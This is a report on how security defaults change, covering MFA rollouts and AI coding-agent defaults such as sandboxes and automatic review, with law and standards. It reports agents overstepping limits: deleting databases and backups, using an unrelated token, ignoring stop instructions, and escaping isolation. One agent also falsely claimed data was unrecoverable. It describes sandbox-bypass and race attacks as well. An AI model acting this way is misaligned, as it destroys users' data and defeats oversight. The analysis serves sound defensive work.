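Many employees also stayed with the default 3% rate and money market fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. The company added 50 cents for each dollar an employee saved, up to 6% of pay, so those who stayed at 3% received only half the available match once they qualified. Econlib (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea warning that automatic enrolment may even lower total savings after a few years. A weak security default could do similar harm if customers who would otherwise have picked something stronger keep it.

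Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets from 35 articles, covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In yes-or-no choices, this meant uptake rose by 27 percentage points. But the results varied widely. Of the 58 effects, 46 were clearly positive, ten were not statistically significant and two were clearly negative.

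Researchers have proposed three explanations for the effect. The first is that keeping a default takes no effort, while changing it means finding the setting and making a decision. The second is that people take the default as advice, assuming that whoever chose it thinks it is right for them. Madrian and Shea found signs that employees treated their company's default fund this way. The third is that people are attached to the current state, so giving up the default feels like a loss. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects in studies where the default came across as advice or as the current state.

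Defaults can imply advice, so a customer who finds an AI agent's sandbox off may conclude that the vendor thinks most people don't need it. Turning MFA on by default mainly saves effort for the administrator. A new employee can join a pension plan without doing anything, but someone whose employer turns on MFA still has to register a phone and then use it.

Average effects like these may be too high because researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this publication bias and found that eight studies appeared to be missing, but allowing for them raised the estimate to 0.80. They advise caution because such tests can be unreliable when results vary this much. In 2022, Maier and colleagues reanalysed a larger collection of studies of many kinds of "nudges", including defaults and reminders. After correcting for publication bias,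 they found little evidence of an average effect. That average covers very different techniques, so it doesn't show that defaults in particular fail.

Defaults also seem to matter less when people take time to choose. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments and combined the results with those of four pilots. The default gave an option a clear advantage when people decided quickly, but a trivial advantage or none when they took longer. A default may therefore have less influence on an administrator who weighs each setting carefully than on a programmer who installs an agent in a hurry.

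An average from experiments is therefore a poor guide to what one default will do. Company records on MFA are more useful because they cover millions of real accounts, but they also have publication bias, since the companies choose which results to announce.

### Automatic enrolment and compulsion

Several companies eventually stopped relying on persuasion and either turned MFA on but let customers turn it off, or made it compulsory. The figures below are the companies' own. Google's come from Kim (2022), *Making you safer with 2SV*; GitHub's from *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024); and Snowflake's from *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*. Microsoft's cover its two programmes. A dash means these sources give no figure.

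| Programme | Who it covers | Uptake | Compromised accounts | Lockouts and support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft consumer accounts, compulsory from 2013 | Every account older than 60 days | 100% have a second factor registered | Down more than 80% | Unaided recovery from a forgotten password up from 16% to over 90% |
| Microsoft security defaults, opt-out, from 2019 | New organisations, then existing ones that had never changed their security settings | Over 80% of new and 94% of existing organisations kept them on | 80% fewer than at organisations without them | – |
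| Google, automatic enrolment from 2021 | Over 150 million users, plus 2 million YouTube creators for whom it was compulsory | – | Down 50% | – |
| GitHub, compulsory from 2023 | People who contribute code, in stages | Nearly 95% | – | MFA support requests down by a third |
| Snowflake, compulsory in stages, 2025–26 | People who log in with a password, except on trial and reader accounts | – | – | Deadlines extended |

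Microsoft requires consumers to register an email address or phone number, but asks for the extra check only when a login looks suspicious. Teams inside the company expected users to hate the rule, but customer retention rose by more than 5%. Many also expected it to lock people out of their accounts, but the registered phone or address helped people who had forgotten their password get back in.

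Business customers set their own login policies, so Microsoft used a default instead. Its "security defaults" require everyone in an organisation to register for MFA and block older login methods that can't use it. Administrators must complete an MFA check at every login, while ordinary users must do so mostly when they use a new device or app. Microsoft introduced the settings for new organisations in October 2019 and began extending them to existing ones in mid-2022.

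Microsoft extended the new default to existing customers, unlike AWS, which left existing storage buckets unchanged. According to *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022), Microsoft began with organisations that had never changed their security settings and weren't using the older login methods. They had expressed no preference, and the change was unlikely to break much. Administrators could refuse the change or postpone it for up to 14 days, and users then had another 14 days to register for multi-factor authentication.

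That selection probably helps explain why 94% kept the settings. The 80% reduction in compromises also calls for some caution, because it compares different organisations and includes the effect of blocking older login methods. The rise in MFA use is harder to dismiss. Among Microsoft's business users, it went from 1.8% to over 25%, partly because the pandemic changed how people worked, and then to 37% by November 2023. Security defaults accounted for more than half of that use.

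Google began automatic enrolment with accounts that already had a suitable backup login method. The YouTube creators needed MFA to access their channels from November 2021, according to Fortune (2021). Kim describes a 50% decrease in compromises "among those users", which sounds like a fall over time. SC Magazine instead takes it to mean that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as others. Under both interpretations, the benefit is much smaller than Microsoft's 99%. One likely reason is that Google already checked suspicious logins on ordinary accounts, so people without MFA had some protection.

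GitHub, where programmers store and share code, began requiring MFA on 13 March 2023, as its *Raising the bar for software security* (2023) had announced. To prevent lockouts, GitHub asked users to confirm 28 days after setup that their MFA still worked, and it says this helped 25% of users repair a mistake or replace a lost factor. Account-recovery requests that needed a lot of staff time fell by 54%, partly because GitHub automated some of the checks. The requirement raised uptake without overwhelming the support team. In describing the change, GitHub doesn't say how many accounts were hijacked before and after it, so the security benefit has to be inferred from studies of MFA elsewhere.

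### Snowflake after the 2024 thefts

Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other companies, let its customers decide whether to use MFA until thieves broke into many of their accounts in 2024. The thieves logged in with passwords that malware had stolen, in some cases years earlier, and the accounts they entered did not have MFA. Snowflake and Mandiant, a security company that investigated, notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected. The victims included Ticketmaster and AT&T. Snowflake could blame its customers for leaving MFA off, as AWS had with public buckets.

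Snowflake nevertheless turned MFA on by default for new accounts from October 2024 and said it would block password-only logins by November 2025 (Snowflake). Cybersecurity Dive describes a plan with three stages, in April, August and November 2025.

Snowflake's timetable slipped by almost a year. Many customers had reporting tools and automated programs that logged in with only a password, and a program can't approve a login on a phone. Snowflake moved the last stage to August–October 2026 after customers said the earlier deadlines were too complex to meet. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) describes a tool that shows administrators which users and programs would lose access and lets them manage an extension.

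Microsoft ran into the same difficulty when it went from turning MFA on by default to requiring it for its cloud customers. By March 2025 it required MFA from everyone who signed in to the Azure website, where customers manage their cloud servers and data (Microsoft). It began extending the rule to command-line and automation tools that October, but let customers delay until July 2026, according to Microsoft's *Enable multifactor authentication for your Azure tenant by October 1, 2025*. Without the delay, scripts that logged in as a person would have stopped working.

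Microsoft had prepared customers more gently in 2023, when it announced login policies that would run for 90 days without blocking anyone. During that time, administrators could see what each policy would have done and adjust it or turn it off. By February 2024, Microsoft had placed such policies in more than 500,000 organisations, according to *Auto rollout of Conditional Access policies in Microsoft Entra ID* (Gupta, 2024). Before enforcing a sandbox, an agent vendor could similarly record which commands the sandbox would have stopped.

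Automatic enrolment seems to work well for customers who have no particular reason to refuse, and it lets the others opt out. Making multi-factor authentication mandatory also covers the customers who would opt out, which matters when a break-in would harm other people. But the vendor then has to deal with every old tool and script that it breaks.

### Repeated login prompts

As more organisations adopted MFA, attackers began to exploit its most convenient form, the "approve" button on a phone. An attacker with a stolen password would trigger repeated login requests until the user approved one, out of annoyance or by mistake. Some also posed as IT support to make the requests seem genuine. Tech.co reports that Microsoft attributed 382,000 attacks to this technique in 2022, and names Uber and Cisco among the companies targeted.

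*Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that about 1% of users approve an attacker's MFA request on the first try. An attacker with working passwords for 500 employees could therefore expect about five approvals from one request to each.

Microsoft responded with number matching, in which the login screen shows a two-digit number and the user has to type it into the phone app. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve the request by accident. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, explains in *Implementing Number Matching* that sending more requests doesn't help the attacker either, because each has a new number. In trials with customers, Microsoft eliminated these attacks by combining number matching with details of the login's location and the app being accessed.

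Microsoft first offered number matching as an opt-in protection in November 2021, and by September 2022 almost 10,000 organisations were using it daily. On 8 May 2023 Microsoft began enforcing it for all push notifications in its Authenticator app and removing administrators' control over the setting, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft enforces number matching to fight MFA fatigue attacks* (2023). The change made logging in slightly less convenient, since people could no longer approve logins from a smartwatch (SC Magazine).

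An attacker can still trick someone into passing on the number, for example through a fake login page. Stronger methods, such as security keys, prevent this by working only with the real site. By April 2025, 92% of Microsoft's employee productivity accounts used phishing-resistant methods (Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft Reports 92% Adoption Rate for Phishing-Resistant MFA Among Corporate Users*).

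An agent's approval prompts have the same weakness as the "approve" button on a login request. But the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands, while only about 1% of users approve an unexpected login on the first try. The people, the tasks and the questions they had to answer were all very different. Logins are fairly rare, and users always have to answer the same question, whether they are trying to log in right now. They can answer it without any technical knowledge, and a request that arrives when they aren't logging in is already suspicious.

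An agent prompts the user while they are working with it, sometimes dozens of times an hour, and each prompt may concern a different action. Number matching would show that the user was present, but not that they understood the command. In the failing-test example, the programmer started the agent herself, so she could copy the number correctly and still approve the command that sends her key to a stranger.

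A closer equivalent would require users to show that they know what the action will do, such as by typing the name of a database before the agent deletes it. That could work for rare, irreversible actions. For a hundred ordinary commands a day, it would take even longer than the careful reading that many users already skip.

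## What has made agent makers change a default?

Microsoft took 18 months to turn number matching from an option into a requirement, and AWS took more than four years to block public access to all new storage buckets. Agent makers have sometimes moved much faster. Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code less than five months after introducing it. Replit, a service where people build and host apps with a coding agent, announced a new default within days of an accident.

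The table compares six changes. Railway, a cloud host, is included because a Cursor agent deleted a database there.

| Product | Old setting | New setting | Date | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Agent worked on the live database | Separate databases for development and live use | Announced July 2025 | The agent deleted a customer's live database |
| OpenClaw | Control panel could run without a password | Password or token required | January 2026 | Researchers found exposed installations |
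| Railway | One type of request deleted data immediately | Deletion takes effect after a delay | April 2026 | A Cursor agent deleted a database and its backups |
| Codex on Windows | Approval for nearly every command, or full access | Sandbox around commands | Between September 2025 and May 2026 | No accident named |
| Zed | Rules for individual commands, no sandbox | Sandbox on for all users | Release 1.14 | No specific accident named |
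| Claude Code | Approval prompts | Automatic review | August 2026, all plans by late September | Almost five months as an option |

Only Anthropic appears to have published measurements of how its change affected safety.

### Accidents led to narrow repairs

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's agent. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data.

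The agent had been working on the same database as the live app. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one, so that the agent would normally change only the development copy. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. The separation limits what the agent can reach, whereas Lemkin had relied on a written rule that the agent could ignore.

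OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. As it became popular in January 2026, security researchers found that strangers could open some installations' control panels over the internet. OpenClaw trusted connections from the same machine, and common forwarding software made outside connections look local. By the end of the month, the scanning company Censys had counted more than 21,000 exposed installations. A release at about that time removed the option to run the control panel without a password or token.

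In February, OpenClaw began deleting the email of Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had asked it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the agent had to shorten its record of the conversation, which removed the instruction to wait. It kept deleting after she messaged it to stop, so she had to run to the computer to stop it.

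In early March, OpenClaw began giving new installations a basic set of messaging tools instead of broad access to the computer. The change followed weeks of bad publicity and may have been a response to it. The stricter default didn't last, since OpenClaw's setup guide later listed a broader set of coding tools as the default.

The April 2026 case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a Cursor agent ran into a credentials problem during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it allowed almost anything, including deletion. One request deleted the live database and the backups Railway kept with it.

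Railway recovered the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, explained that the agent had used an old type of request that lacked the delay Railway applied to deletions elsewhere. Railway added the delay to that type of request too. The clearest change therefore came from Railway, the host, and no one has tied a comparable change in Cursor's approval settings to the incident.

These repairs mostly blocked the specific action that had caused the damage. Replit's agent could still wreck a development database, and a Cursor agent that finds a powerful token could still delete data at another host. The repairs were also fairly easy, since software teams commonly keep test and live databases apart and Railway already delayed other deletions. The accidents probably determined when the companies acted, and how easy the repairs were probably influenced which ones they chose.

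Some accidents lead to no obvious change. In the same month as the Replit deletion, product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Google's Gemini CLI had lost his files. It had tried to create a folder, didn't detect that this had failed, and moved the files to the nonexistent folder. Nine months later, there was still no clear sign that Gemini CLI's sandbox was on by default. A sandbox that let the agent write to those files might not have saved them, but automatic backups could have.

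### Sandboxes that replaced prompts

OpenAI built its Windows sandbox because Codex users on Windows had two poor options. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that when he joined the Codex team in September 2025, these users could either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give the agent full access. Codex could use existing tools to confine commands on macOS and Linux, but Windows had nothing suitable.

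Wiesen considered several Windows features. One worked well for apps whose needs are known in advance, which isn't true of a coding agent. Another ran programs in a disposable desktop, away from the user's real project, and wasn't available on Windows Home. A third would have given other low-trust programs on the machine access to the project folder.

The first working version needed no administrator rights. It gave the agent's commands an extra identity and let them write only where Windows allowed both that identity and the user to write. To limit network access, it changed the settings that ordinary tools follow to send their traffic to a dead address. A program could ignore those settings and still connect, so the limit could not stop hostile code.

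OpenAI then accepted a harder setup in return for a stronger limit. The new version needs administrator rights to create two separate Windows accounts for the agent's commands and to set the firewall to block outbound traffic from one of those accounts. OpenAI still offers the version that doesn't need administrator rights as a fallback.

*Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026) dates Wiesen's account to 13 May 2026. Wiesen's reasons for the change are that constant approval was tedious, full access was risky, and Windows users should have the same protection as everyone else. He doesn't mention an accident or give figures for how often people chose full access before or after the change.

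Zed gives similar reasons for turning on its sandbox: approving each action is tedious, and an agent with no limits can "wreak havoc". By default, the agent's terminal and fetch tools cannot write outside the project, change its version-control records or use the network. Codex's commands also start offline. Zed's agent can ask for more access if it gives a reason, but it may never ask to write to the version-control records, because it could plant a program there that later runs outside the sandbox.

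Zed already had rules for individual commands, but an agent can easily get around them. If a rule bans commands that begin with "git", the agent can write and run a small script that calls git. A sandbox restricts what the script can do, whatever its name.

A sandbox is also harder to build correctly than a list of rules. Zed describes an attack in which an agent asks for access to a harmless-looking folder inside the project. Between the user clicking "allow" and the command starting, a second agent replaces the folder with a link to the user's home directory. A sandbox that missed the switch would then allow writes to the home directory. The gap lasts a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker can keep trying. Zed's sandbox detects the switch and refuses to run the command.

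### Claude Code's move to automatic review

Anthropic moved Claude Code from approval prompts to automatic review in stages. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) gives the launch dates, and its release notes record the later changes.

| Date in 2026 | Status of automatic review |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Opt-in preview on the Team plan |
| June | Opt-in through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms |
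| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25–28 September | Default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider |
| 29 September | Default for some scripted sessions, a change that Anthropic largely reversed on 16 October |
| Late October | Planned default for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

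Anthropic has therefore made the change for Enterprise customers in Claude Code, about three weeks late. On 7 August it had said it planned to do so "in the coming month". Administrators can still choose a different default or turn automatic review off. According to Anthropic, new tasks in Cowork, its office agent, start with automatic review by default for Pro, Max and Team customers but not for Enterprise customers.

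Anthropic removed the charge for the reviewer before it changed the default in September, as it had for subscribers in August. On 19 September it moved API and Enterprise users to a version that runs on Anthropic's servers at no extra charge, and it changed their default within ten days.

Anthropic said it changed the default mainly because users approved almost every prompt (93% in its March account and 97% in August) and wanted agents to work for longer without supervision.

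Customers had also shown they wanted something like it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, Kai Zhou, who had begun building his own version before Anthropic released one. It sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90% automatically, and passed sensitive actions to a person through Slack. Nuro's engineers hated permission prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to let them skip permissions altogether.

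### Is automatic review a safer default?

Unlike the other five changes, this one replaced an active human check with an automatic one. Whether that makes Claude Code safer depends on how people used the prompts.

For many users, the human check had become a formality. A quarter of interactive sessions already started in bypass mode, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A user who moves from bypass mode to automatic review gains a check. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, wanted the speed of bypass mode without the risk that the agent would follow a planted instruction.

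Anthropic also describes three actions that the reviewer stopped inside the company. In one, the agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account. A tired person might easily approve any of these. But Anthropic picked these three examples, so they don't show how often the reviewer succeeds.

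The reviewer has become stricter in some ways since March. It is now designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. Users who want such an action must leave automatic review or run the command themselves. In September, Anthropic extended the review to read-only and sandboxed commands in cases where the review runs on Anthropic's servers.

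The strongest argument against the new default is that automatic review might be worse for people who did read the prompts, as Anthropic conceded in March. Its launch announcement called asking before every file change and command "a safe default", and Anthropic still recommended using automatic review in isolated environments. By August, automatic review was the default on ordinary laptops, with the sandbox off. When Anthropic announced that change, it kept a warning about high-stakes production work but did not repeat the advice about isolation.

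Anthropic had tested the reviewer much more by then, which could justify the change of advice. But the tests mostly compared automatic review with approval prompts or no check. They didn't compare it with a sandbox that is on by default, as in Codex and Zed. Automatic review could be better than prompts but still a weaker default than review combined with a sandbox.

Some of the customers Anthropic presents as successes also kept human checks for certain work. Kunsman goes back to approving commands himself when a session touches production systems. Zhou reviews Claude Code's comments on other people's proposed changes before they go out, and Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands. Evan Magnussen, the platform engineering manager at Garner Health, set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people. These customers understood the reviewer well enough to adjust it, which someone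 who accepts the default probably won't do.

Vonk (2026) raises the same concern in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*. He had switched to automatic review in June and liked it, but pointed out that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Anthropic did show a notice in the product, and it didn't change any default that an administrator had set.

Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, is more critical, arguing that the later extension to every plan "quietly loosened" the protection of teams that updated without checking their settings. The change was in the release notes, though Ganglani noticed it only in late November, almost two months later. His complaint is fair for teams that had relied on reading each command, but teams whose members mostly clicked "allow" had already lost most of that protection.

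Anthropic also benefits commercially. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions with automatic review as with the previous default, so people probably use it more. This commercial benefit doesn't make the safety results wrong, but it is a good reason to want independent tests on ordinary work.

On the current evidence, automatic review is probably safer for the typical user and less safe for a careful one. Careful users can easily switch back with a keyboard shortcut, whereas people who had stopped reading prompts were much less likely to change a setting to protect themselves. This supports the new default over the old one, but it isn't a reason to keep the sandbox off.

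### Defaults that became looser

A Claude Code release on 1 July 2026 introduced a default that let the agent carry on using its own judgement if the user didn't answer its question within 60 seconds (Alders, 2026, *Claude Code*). The release notes didn't mention the change, and users had to learn from one another how to turn it off. Almost nobody defended the default, which lasted only briefly.

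A complaint on GitHub drew 384 approving reactions and 143 comments. Two days after the release, Anthropic reversed the default and made the timeout opt-in. A repost of the release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, confirms the change. Alders says that Claude did most of the research for his timeline, so its finer details deserve some caution.

The timeout covered the agent's questions about how to proceed, not its requests for permission to run a command. Such questions can still matter a great deal to safety, for example if the agent asks which of two databases to clear. In September, Anthropic chose the opposite response for prompts about dangerous deletions. If nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command and suggests that the agent rewrite it. Both designs keep an unattended agent working.

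Other looser defaults attracted less attention. According to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*, Claude's browser tools now block only adult content and known piracy sites by default. Banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges now only trigger a request for permission. Harmonic sells security products for companies that use AI, so it has a reason to emphasise such gaps.

Anthropic's release notes for the autumn contain several more:

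- From 17 September, browser actions that the automatic reviewer had approved no longer went through the browser extension's separate check of each site. The change fixed an error that had been stopping legitimate work.
- On 7 October, Anthropic withdrew a message telling the agent that a refusal covered the outcome as well as the exact command. Without it, an agent might be more willing to try another route to the same result.
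- From 9 November, add-ons that Claude writes to change how Claude Code works could turn on without asking when automatic review or bypass mode was on. The tools those add-ons use also stopped triggering prompts, even if the user had a rule requiring one, although rules that block a tool still applied.

Over the same months, Anthropic tightened other defaults. Anthropic (2026) describes a June change that made Claude Code ask before writing files that can run code, even in a mode that otherwise accepts edits automatically. In September, Anthropic stopped project settings from weakening a sandbox that an administrator requires. In November, for some customers whose actions Anthropic's server could not check, Claude Code began to prompt or refuse instead of falling back to the older reviewer.

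None of these changes had an announcement like the one for automatic review, and the release notes seldom give reasons. A history based on announcements and news stories would miss nearly all of them, both those that tightened defaults and those that loosened them.

### Which causes have the most support?

The timing of default changes links them most clearly to public incidents. Replit and Railway changed defaults within days of an accident, and their chief executives connected the two. But earlier research found 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and accidents are known to have prompted only a handful of default changes, so most accidents probably change no default. The ones that did were embarrassing, easy to understand and easy to keep from recurring in the same way.

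The availability of a less intrusive protection better explains the broader changes. Codex on Windows, Zed and Claude Code all changed how the agent works in every session. All three vendors complained about the burden of approval prompts, so they had a reason to act even if nobody had lost data.

Customer demand contributed to Claude Code's change. Zhou's prototype is better evidence of that demand than later praise, because he worked on the problem before Anthropic had anything to sell him. Demand can also favour weaker protection. Users who hate prompts may be just as happy with bypass mode, and the outcome at Nuro depended on a company that refused to allow it. But users who complained about the 60-second timeout wanted to keep prompts that wait for an answer.

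The evidence that competition led agent makers to change defaults is weaker. Codex had a sandbox by default and an optional automatic reviewer before Claude Code changed its default, and Anthropic compared its results directly with those of Codex in its announcement. Anthropic was clearly watching its rival, but it didn't give competition as a reason, and companies rarely say they are copying a competitor. Elastic provides a much clearer example, because it made its security features free soon after Amazon released a rival version.

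Regulation is the cause with the least evidence in these cases. No vendor cited a law or a regulator as the reason for its change. Legal concerns did have some indirect influence through customers such as Nuro, which found bypass mode unacceptable because it was worried about liability and security.

These cases can't support a firm ranking of the causes. Journalists report spectacular accidents, and vendors publish reasons that make them look careful, so changes made for those reasons are easier to find than one made after a large customer complained privately. Vendors also don't publish the changes they considered and rejected. The causes overlap too. An accident may speed up work on a sandbox that engineers were already building, and customers may ask for a protection only after reading about someone else's accident.

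A better test would be to record every default that became stricter or looser across all releases of several agents over a year or two, then compare the dates with those of accidents, price changes and competitors' releases. Claude Code's public release notes make part of this possible, but they can omit important changes, as the unannounced timeout shows.

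## What would laws and standards require of agent defaults?

No agent maker that tightened a default in 2025 or 2026 cited a law as the reason, and few laws would have applied. Lawmakers have some experience regulating the defaults of other products, beginning with passwords.

### Shared passwords and a voluntary pledge

Many routers and cameras used to ship with the same password on every unit. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of devices by trying about 60 common username and password combinations. Since January 2020, California has required makers of connected devices to include reasonable security. A device that people can log in to from outside the local network meets that standard if each unit has its own password, or if the owner must set up a new login before using it. In April 2024, the UK banned shared default passwords on consumer devices, with fines of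 up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Anyone can check compliance by buying two units and comparing their passwords, so the laws have probably changed many new products. Their effect on break-ins is much less clear. Attackers still take over devices with factory passwords, but many of those devices are older than the laws or were sold in other countries. Both laws cover only physical devices, so neither applies to a downloaded agent. A sandbox is also harder to prescribe than a unique password, which costs almost nothing and rarely gets in the owner's way.

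CISA tried a voluntary approach in May 2024 with its Secure by Design pledge. At the launch, 68 software companies signed it, and more than 250 had signed within a year. The companies promised measurable progress on seven goals, including wider use of MFA, fewer default passwords and better evidence for customers who suspect an intrusion.

Companies that signed the pledge report their own results and face no penalty for missing a goal. AWS reported that more than 750,000 root users, who have full control of an account, turned on MFA between April and October 2024. Snowflake cited the pledge when it made MFA the default for new accounts. But AWS had announced its MFA requirement in 2023, before the pledge existed, and Snowflake acted soon after thieves broke into its customers' accounts. Although the pledge may have given companies a deadline and a reason to publish figures, it is hard to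 credit it with decisions they already had other reasons to make.

### The EU's secure-by-default duty

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) goes much further, because it makes secure defaults a legal duty for a wide range of software. Products must "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration", according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*, and users must be able to reset a product to its original state. The only exception is that a manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. A vendor that sells the same coding agent to thousands of companies probably couldn't use that exception by adding a clause to its standard terms.

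The Act requires manufacturers to turn on automatic security updates by default where appropriate, with an easy way to opt out. Products must also record security-relevant activity unless the user opts out. The Act does not mention sandboxes, approval prompts or network limits for agents, so whether an agent that runs commands with the user's full access is "secure by default" depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment and on whether a regulator accepts it.

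The European Commission published guidance on such assessments in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a manufacturer has to judge risks against the legal standard, not by its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. Under this interpretation, a vendor could no longer justify leaving a protection off because friction and running costs exceed its own share of the losses, as in the earlier formula. But the guidance isn't legally binding, and the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of security, so a vendor could still argue that a sandbox would prevent its product from working as intended.

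The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026. The other main obligations, including the one on defaults, apply from 11 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Breaking the core requirements can then lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities can also order a recall and carry out coordinated inspections in which officials buy products under a false identity.

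The Act's reach depends on how the vendor supplies the agent and whether anyone makes money from it.

| Kind of agent | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Commercial agent installed on the user's machine | Yes, including the vendor's own remote processing that the agent needs to work |
| Agent that runs entirely on the vendor's servers | Generally not; separate EU security rules cover many cloud services |
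| Free open-source agent that nobody monetises | Not as a product, but an organisation that gives it sustained support may have lighter duties as its "steward" |
| Free open-source agent that helps its maker sell another service | Probably |

Claude Code and the Codex command-line tool are therefore likely to be covered by the Act when people install them, as are the models they depend on, which run on the vendors' servers. The Codex tool is open source, but it is still likely to be covered because it brings OpenAI paying customers. If an agent uses another company's model, that model is generally not part of the agent maker's product.

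The Act generally does not cover agents that people use only through a browser. This gap is limited because the Act does cover installed versions, which more often start without a sandbox.

An agent designed before December 2027 may not stay exempt. Orrick explains that a software update can count as a new product if it changes the intended purpose or significantly alters the security risks. An agent that gains new powers every few months could soon count as a new product, and so might one whose update turns off an important protection.

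### What the rules written for agents would change

The main official texts on agents focus on which controls should exist and seldom specify which should be on by default. In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. ETSI, a European standards body, has an AI security standard, EN 304 223, and the US standards institute NIST runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative. In Congress, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026, and Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September.

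| Text | Who it binds | What it would turn on by default | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance | Nobody | Stopping to ask a person when uncertain; detailed logs | None | Published |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Companies that adopt it or accept it in a contract | No particular agent setting | Contracts and audits | Published, voluntary |
| NIST initiative | Nobody | No particular setting | None | Under way since February 2026 |
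| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST, federal agencies and their contractors | Left for NIST to decide | Federal purchasing | Introduced in the House |
| AI AGENT Act | Very large online platforms and agents that act on them | Records of actions; no access without the user's express permission | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | In a Senate committee |

The sponsors of both bills cite the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. No customer's default settings played a part in the breach, which may help explain why the bills deal mainly with identifying agents and controlling their access.

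The six-agency guidance comes closest to a list of secure defaults. It recommends that developers build in thorough logging by default and that agents fail safe by default, stopping and passing the problem to a person in uncertain situations. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't fit the fail-safe recommendation well, because it lets commands run without it when it can't start.

The same guidance recommends isolation, and a person's approval for actions where a mistake would be serious, such as deleting critical records, but it doesn't specify that vendors should ship either switched on. It also advises using a second agent to check tasks against policy, much as automatic review does. A vendor could therefore cite the guidance to support quite different products. The guidance is stricter for customers, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

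ETSI's standard grew out of a voluntary UK government code and covers AI systems from design to disposal. One provision limits a system's permissions on other systems to those it needs. Most of the requirements concern how a company assesses, documents and manages risks, so a vendor could probably leave a sandbox off and still comply if it justified the decision. ETSI did not write the standard as a way for companies to show compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, although some of the same work may be useful for both.

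NIST's initiative supports industry standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. It may eventually shape defaults, because large buyers often copy NIST's recommendations into contracts. But the Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a year after enactment to write standards for controlling agents, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought in September that the existing work was not enough.

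*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, says those standards would help organisations keep an inventory of every agent on their systems, verify who built it, watch it in real time and cut off its access at any moment. These controls help an administrator who uses them, but they would not necessarily change what happens when a programmer installs an agent and accepts the default settings.

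The standards would remain voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. The bill's supporters include GoDaddy and Infoblox, which favour open standards for identifying agents. Infoblox wants these built on the domain name system, which is central to both companies' businesses. This commercial interest may help explain why the bill puts identity ahead of defaults, though it doesn't make the idea a bad one.

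The AI AGENT Act covers agents that shop, post or manage accounts on platforms with more than 50 million US customers. It has been before the Senate Commerce Committee since 21 July (US Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Platforms would have to let users delegate these tasks to an agent, and the agent's provider would have to register with the FTC. A coding agent working on a local project would fall outside the bill. A browser agent such as Comet might too, because the bill does not address agents that control a user's own browser, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

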